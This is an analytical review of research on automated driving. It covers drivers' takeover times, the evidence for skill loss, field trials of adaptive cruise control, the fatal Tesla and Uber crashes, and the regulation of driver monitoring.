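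Eriksson's thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, reports that when drivers only had to monitor the car, their median time to take control was 4.57 seconds, with a range of 1.98 to 25.75 seconds. When drivers were reading a magazine, the median was 6.06 seconds and the range was 3.18 to 20.99 seconds. In the 25 earlier papers that Eriksson and Stanton reviewed, mostly about urgent takeovers, the median was 2.47 seconds.

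The range of takeover times matters more to designers than the average. If a car stopped driving six seconds after its takeover request, about half of the drivers who were reading would not yet have taken over. The average doesn't show how much longer the slowest drivers need, and a short warning puts those drivers in danger. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety*, Eriksson warns that a lead time of seven seconds, taken from research on emergencies, could make drivers swerve or brake harshly in ordinary traffic.

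The maximum, 25.75 seconds, is also a poor design target because it comes from one takeover out of roughly 300. The driver, who was not reading a magazine, may have been waiting for a safe moment, as instructed, and could perhaps have acted much sooner in an emergency. Choosing a proportion of drivers to accommodate makes more sense. According to the thesis, designers conventionally aim for 90%.

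Eriksson repeated the monitoring condition on public roads in a Tesla Model S and reports a correlation of 0.97 between takeover times on the road and in the simulator. The correlation means that the times followed a similar pattern, but Stapel and colleagues note that the drivers on the road were about 1.5 seconds faster on average. Unlike the simulator drivers, they had used automation before.

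More recent research supports the emphasis on variation. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that takeover times are typically skewed, with a minority of drivers needing much longer than average. Experiments commonly allow seven seconds, but some of the reviewed studies suggest this is too short for most drivers in real conditions. Recommendations range from five to 15 seconds.

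Liang and colleagues propose that the car should predict how long its driver will need to take over and then add a buffer. In the studies they compared, the recommended time exceeded the typical takeover time by an average of six seconds. If the buffer is too long, drivers may treat the early request as a false alarm. The researchers expect outcomes to improve as the time allowed grows and then to decline slowly, but nobody has yet measured this relationship. Their scheme also assumes that the car can detect when it is about to reach its limits, so it doesn't help with a silent failure.

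### Short drives and forewarned drivers

About two-thirds of the experiments that de Winter and colleagues pooled used simulators that did not move. On real roads, drivers have said that feeling ACC begin to slow the car draws their attention to a developing conflict. Not feeling the car slow might also alert them to a failure, so simulators without motion may exaggerate how often drivers miss failures. On the other hand, a simulated crash cannot injure anyone, and drivers who know they will be asked to intervene have reason to stay ready. Eriksson's drivers never waited more than 45 seconds for a request.

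Knowing about a risk doesn't always keep people attentive, however. Omae and colleagues told 30 test-track participants that the automated car's steering might fail, but eight fell asleep. When the steering wheel suddenly turned, half responded within about a second, but some took more than five, especially after an hour of driving.

The experiments in the 2014 review lasted an hour on average, including practice, and none lasted longer than three. *Multimodal interface and reliability displays* cites an estimate that drivers need two to three weeks of daily use to master ACC. Most participants were therefore beginners. Larsson and colleagues found that drivers who had used ACC before responded faster when another vehicle cut in. Experience may also make drivers complacent, and a single session cannot show which effect is larger.

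Ordinary driving is also an imperfect standard of comparison. *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* asks whether people filmed asleep in automated cars would have stayed awake in ordinary ones. The study compared automation with a carefully matched manual drive, and automation may have caused less fatigue than online videos and some earlier research suggested.

### Loss of driving skill

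Stanton and Marsden predicted that driving skills will fade with automation. A proper test would measure people's manual driving before and after months of using automation, and compare the results with those of similar people who had not used it. There is little long-term evidence of this kind, and slow takeovers after a few minutes or hours of automation do not test the prediction.

Researchers have more often measured manual driving straight after an automated drive. De Winter and colleagues list several such studies, including one by Skottke and colleagues (2014), that found signs of poorer lane keeping, shorter gaps to the vehicle ahead or slower reactions. The effects tend to be small, and a change that appears within one session is more likely to be a temporary carry-over than the decay of a skill built up over years, though later papers sometimes cite Skottke's work as evidence of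 skill degradation.

Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Levitan and colleagues found that people kept to their lane better after automated driving than before it, but held their speed less steadily. They may simply have shifted their attention from speed to lane keeping. In other studies, the manual group had spent longer getting used to the simulator's controls, so the automated group could have driven worse without having lost any skill.

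In interviews for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, some Tesla drivers described manual driving as uncomfortable or frightening. One said, "I used to be very comfortable driving on my own." Such accounts are evidence of lost confidence, and perhaps of dependence, but nobody measured how well these people drove. Another driver felt out of control going downhill in a conventional car because it lacked the Tesla's regenerative braking. That driver had got used to a different kind of car, so the reaction is not evidence of lost driving skill.

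The evidence on airline pilots is stronger. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), Casner and colleagues (2014) showed that flying skills, especially cognitive ones such as navigating and recalling procedures, degrade when pilots rarely practise them. The International Air Transport Association now advises pilots to fly manually regularly.

Accidents are less clear evidence of skill loss. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* treats skill degradation as a key factor in the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, when the crew stalled the aircraft after control passed to them from the automation. But the passage it quotes from the accident report concerns the absence of training in manual flying at high altitude, which would mean the pilots had never learned the skill rather than lost it through automation.

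If drivers resemble pilots, automation may weaken their braking and steering less than their ability to anticipate hazards and judge what other drivers will do. A test of emergency braking alone could miss such a loss. Systems that control both speed and steering are spreading, and *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (2026) reports that about 28% of newly registered vehicles worldwide had one in 2024. The more everyday driving people hand over to these systems, including in cities, the less practice they will get.

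## Evidence from cars on the road

In his 2019 editorial, Stanton returned to the four problems he and Marsden had taken from aviation: disappointing benefits, unreliable equipment, loss of skill, and designs that lead people into error. He wrote that "all of these predicted shortfalls have come to fruition", and cited two recent crashes, one of a Tesla and one of an Uber test car. Elsewhere in the editorial he was more cautious, writing that the problems "are beginning to appear" and that "many" of them have reached the roads.

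In their 2023 book *Driving Automation: A Human Factors Perspective*, Young and Stanton ask how to automate cars so that people get the benefits without the pitfalls. This is close to the position of the 1996 paper, so Stanton has not turned against automation.

Two crashes are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, and neither car was using ACC alone. Field trials, in which ordinary people drive equipped cars for weeks, give a better idea of how drivers normally behave.

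### Field trials of ACC

Between July 1996 and September 1997, researchers at the University of Michigan lent ten cars with ACC to 108 drivers, 84 of them for two weeks and 24 for five. The drivers went where they liked. They had only ordinary cruise control in the first week and ACC after that. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, sponsored the trial. According to NHTSA's *Intelligent Cruise Control Field Operational Test* (1998), the drivers covered 114,044 miles, 35,033 of them with ACC on, and nobody crashed while using it.

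The absence of crashes in 35,033 miles is limited evidence of safety. At 95% confidence, it is compatible with a true rate as high as one crash every 11,700 miles, or about one a year for a typical American driver. The researchers also didn't make the ACC fail, whereas Stanton and Young had made it fail in their simulator.

In the trial, drivers kept longer gaps with ACC than when driving manually, and habitual tailgaters either relaxed or switched it off. But drivers also learned to wait when a conflict developed to see whether ACC would deal with it. When they did brake to resolve a conflict, they slowed about twice as hard as when braking out of ordinary cruise control. Nilsson had blamed the simulator crashes into a stationary queue on the same habit of waiting.

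Like Mitsubishi's first system, the ACC in these cars could not operate the brakes, so drivers did all the braking themselves, which probably kept them in practice and reminded them of the system's limits. The researchers expected people to use ACC more once it could brake, which would make any side effects more important. Some drivers may also have come to rely on feeling the car slow as a general alarm, although ACC slows the car only for things its sensor has detected.

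Stanton and Marsden had predicted that people would use ACC on roads other than motorways, and drivers used it twice as much on such roads as they had used ordinary cruise control. This is only weak evidence of misuse, since the researchers had left the drivers free to use ACC anywhere.

Koziol, Inman and colleagues (1999) assessed the trial independently for NHTSA in *Evaluation of the Intelligent Cruise Control System*. They judged driving with ACC safer than driving by hand and, to a lesser extent, safer than driving with ordinary cruise control. They were concerned that some drivers waited for the system to resolve a situation, but thought the benefits far outweighed this risk.

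Their comparison has a weakness, which they partly acknowledge. People mostly turned ACC on when driving was easy, on freeways in light or moderate traffic, so those conditions may explain some of the apparent benefit. The researchers also had to judge safety from gaps, braking and close calls, because there were no ACC crashes. *Safety Benefits Estimation of an Intelligent Cruise Control System* (1999) used data from the same trial to simulate two kinds of rear-end conflict, and estimated that ACC would be about 17% effective at preventing rear-end crashes on US freeways if every vehicle had it. This projection doesn't cover any new kinds of crash that ACC might cause.

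Later trials were also fairly favourable. In a US test of ACC and forward collision warning, NHTSA found ACC "benign from a traffic safety perspective", with far fewer gaps of under a second and less overtaking. A European trial that began in 2008 involved more than 900 cars and trucks. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Adaptive cruise control and forward collision warning systems can reduce harsh braking* reports a 67% reduction in harsh braking with the two systems together. The warning may account for much of the reduction, since it alerts a driver who has stopped paying attention, and ACC alone does not.

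Trials have produced conflicting results on distraction. One European trial found that drivers using ACC were about three times more likely to be doing something else while driving, but a US trial of 66 drivers found no difference. Both results could be right if people choose to use ACC when the road is quiet, and also choose those times to use a phone or eat.

### Partial automation on public roads

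The evidence is more worrying when the car also steers. In *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?* (2018), Banks, Eriksson and colleagues analysed video from Eriksson's on-road study of takeover times. Twelve people each drove a Tesla Model S for about 40 minutes on motorways and other roads in Warwickshire, with a safety driver beside them. All had used driver assistance before, and the researchers reminded them that they were responsible for the car whether or not Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation, was on.

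Autopilot displayed a warning after 60 seconds without hands on the wheel. Eleven of the 12 drivers triggered it, 20 times in all, and on seven of those occasions the driver still hadn't responded 15 seconds later, when an alarm sounded. Banks and colleagues reported 21.75 minutes of hands-free time in about eight hours of driving. That total is exactly 20 periods of 60 seconds plus seven of 15 seconds, so it leaves out every shorter spell and must be too low. But a driver with no hands on the wheel may still be watching the road, and the researchers did not track the drivers' eyes.

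Four drivers made a total of five mode errors. One of them wanted to see whether Autopilot would take an exit, and kept both hands hovering near the wheel. A slight touch switched Autopilot off without the driver noticing, so for a moment neither the driver nor Autopilot was steering. When the car failed to leave the motorway, the driver took hold of the wheel and said, "Don't worry, I had a handle on it".

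This is the kind of error that Stanton and Marsden predicted, and a third of the drivers made it within 40 minutes. The rate among owners could be quite different, because these drivers had received only a brief introduction to the car and the experiment required them to switch repeatedly between manual and automated driving, which gave them more chances to get the mode wrong.

The study also found some sign of distrust, which the 1996 paper had predicted too. One driver received a collision warning about a car waiting in a turning lane, which a manual driver would not have considered a hazard. The driver took over and didn't use Autopilot again. Two other drivers did something unrelated to driving, including one who drank coffee for about 11 seconds with no hands on the wheel. People also do such things in ordinary cars, and the study had no manual drive for comparison.

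Banks and colleagues concluded that drivers should either keep control of speed or steering, or have no part in the driving. ACC alone meets this condition because the driver still steers.

In *Partially automated driving has higher workload than manual driving*, Kim, Revell and colleagues (2023), including Stanton, compared three partially automated cars on the road. The sample was small, but the higher workload they found agrees with the slower responses to sounds that Stapel and colleagues measured in Teslas. This result is hard to reconcile with underload as a general explanation of what goes wrong. The two may be compatible if, as Stanton's 2019 editorial suggests, monitoring properly is demanding and people cannot keep it up for long. Underload would then be a problem mainly for drivers who have stopped monitoring.

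### The Tesla crash of May 2016

On 7 May 2016, a lorry turned left across a highway near Williston, Florida, in front of a Tesla Model S travelling at 74 mph. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and the driver died. Autopilot was controlling the speed and steering, and neither the car nor the driver had braked.

NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) reconstructs the journey from the car's data. Autopilot was on for 37 of the 41 minutes, and in that time it detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed seven warnings, six of which progressed to a chime. The driver's last action was to raise the set speed to 74 mph, just under two minutes before the crash.

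The investigators found no mechanical failure. Tesla had not designed the system to identify a vehicle crossing the car's path. Either driver could have seen the other in time to prevent the crash. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It also criticised the system's design, which let the Tesla driver stop paying attention for long periods and use Autopilot where the owner's manual told him not to. The manual restricted automatic steering to roads with entry and exit ramps. This highway had junctions, but the software would have allowed automatic steering on it at up to 90 mph.

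In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB attributed the driver's inattention to over-reliance, but in a separate finding it reported that investigators could not determine the reason for the inattention. His record of ignoring the wheel is good evidence of over-reliance during the journey as a whole, but what he was doing in the last few seconds remains unknown.

NHTSA had already investigated and found no defect. Banks, Plant and Stanton, in *Driver error or designer error* (2018), objected that blaming the driver explains nothing unless one also explains why his behaviour made sense to him. They used the perceptual cycle model, in which people's expectations guide where they look and what they do, and what they see revises their expectations. After about nine months with a system that nearly always worked, the driver would have expected it to cope and had little reason to look for evidence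 that it couldn't. They argued that the primary cause was closer to "designer error", because Tesla had given drivers a monitoring task that people are known to do badly.

This is plausible, but they concede that their reconstruction is subjective and that nobody can validate it. The criticism of the design doesn't depend on the model, since the NTSB reached much the same view from the car's data. Calling the crash a designer error, like calling it a driver error, also ignores the lorry driver, whom the NTSB named first.

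The table sets the crash against the seven predictions of 1996.

| Prediction | Evidence from the crash | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance misses an obstacle | Neither Autopilot nor emergency braking reacted to the lorry | Good |
| An intermittent fault stays hidden | No mechanical failure | None |
| Drivers depend on the system and use it outside its limits | 25 seconds of hands on the wheel in 37 minutes, on a road with junctions | Good |
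| Skills fade | The driver never tried to brake or steer | Unknown |
| Drivers enter wrong settings | Speed set 9 mph over the limit, probably on purpose | Weak |
| Drivers make mode errors | He responded to warnings and adjusted the speed | No sign |
| Drivers take more risks | He was speeding, but had a record of it | Unknown |

The last row needs some explanation. The driver had eight speeding violations between 2010 and 2015 and did not buy the car until 2015, so he may well have driven just as fast without Autopilot. Stanton cites this crash and one other as evidence of "all" the shortfalls, but the driver did not react at all, so the crash provides no evidence about how much driving skill he still had.

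The first row raises a problem for Stanton and Marsden's own remedy. Automatic emergency braking, the co-operative braking they preferred, also failed to respond to the lorry. This braking system is separate from ACC and Autopilot and acts only when a collision is close.

### The Uber crash and the limits of crash cases

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself under the supervision of a paid operator, who had been looking at her phone. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while its own system was driving. The crash supports Bainbridge's point about monitoring, because even someone employed to watch the automation had stopped watching. It is poor evidence about ACC or the cars people buy, because Uber's experimental system was meant to do all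 the driving.

Five days later, a Tesla Model X using Autopilot crashed in Mountain View, California, and its driver died. The NTSB included driver distraction in the probable cause. CIEHF, the UK's professional body for ergonomists, questioned whether that classification was appropriate. The same dispute had arisen over the 2016 crash.

Stanton (2020) listed six fatal crashes from January 2016 to April 2019, five involving Teslas and one the Uber car. Like the air accidents in the 1996 paper, these cases show that a failure can happen, but not how often. In its report on the 2016 crash, the NTSB sought some of the missing figures by recommending that NHTSA require manufacturers to report crashes and the miles driven with automation engaged.

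### Crash rates and driver monitoring

Insurers can compare cars with and without a given system, but they usually don't know whether it was on during a crash. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund, reported little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. It has found that automatic emergency braking roughly halves the rate at which cars run into the vehicle in front. Cars with ACC usually have emergency braking as well, so a low crash rate among them is not good evidence that ACC prevents crashes. The institute's 2024 finding counts against the hope that partial automation would make driving much safer, but it doesn't show that it has made driving more dangerous.

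Regulators have concentrated on whether the driver is paying attention. After the 2016 crash, Tesla shortened the time before a warning to two or three minutes at speeds above 45 mph. If the driver ignored three warnings, automatic steering became unavailable for an hour or until a restart. A much stricter United Nations regulation for lane-keeping systems, due to take effect in 2018, required a visual warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and a controlled shutdown after a minute.

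The NTSB thought touching the steering wheel was a poor measure of attention, because a driver can do it without looking at the road. It recommended that six manufacturers find a better way to detect inattention. General Motors was already using a camera to track the driver's head in the 2018 Cadillac CT6.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States after NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla added warnings through a software update, and in April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. The same month, it began investigating Ford's BlueCruise, which uses a camera to monitor the driver, after two fatal collisions with stationary vehicles. So the regulator, which had found no defect in 2017, has come to share much of the "designer error" view. A camera may reduce over-reliance, but a driver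 can look at the road and still expect the car to brake, as Nilsson's drivers did in 1995.

### What owners believe, and how far ACC has spread

Owners of partially automated cars often overestimate them. In 2022 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published a survey of about 600 regular users of three systems, none of which makes a car self-driving. Among users of General Motors' Super Cruise, 53% said they were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, compared with 42% for Tesla's Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. The survey measured comfort rather than behaviour, but the differences suggest that over-reliance depends heavily on design, marketing or the kind of person who buys each car, and not just on the presence of automation.

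The kind of buyer probably matters. Stanton's editorial describes a questionnaire by Brell and colleagues on 443 drivers' views of autonomous and connected cars. Early adopters of technology saw more benefits and fewer drawbacks than other people did. If the first buyers of automation are also the least worried about it, early figures may overstate misuse among later drivers.

ACC has spread without any comparable alarm, though more slowly than people expected. A 1997 forecast was that it would become common within ten years, but in 2007, twelve years after it first went on sale, it was still mainly an option on expensive cars. The Michigan drivers had liked it from the start, and Koziol and colleagues found that they would pay about $300 for it, so the delay probably had more to do with cost than with distrust. It has since become ordinary equipment.

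Over-reliance and mode errors can appear on a first drive, but loss of skill takes years of regular use. Few drivers had used even adaptive cruise control for that long by 2019, when Stanton wrote that all the predictions had come true, so there had been little opportunity to observe skill loss.
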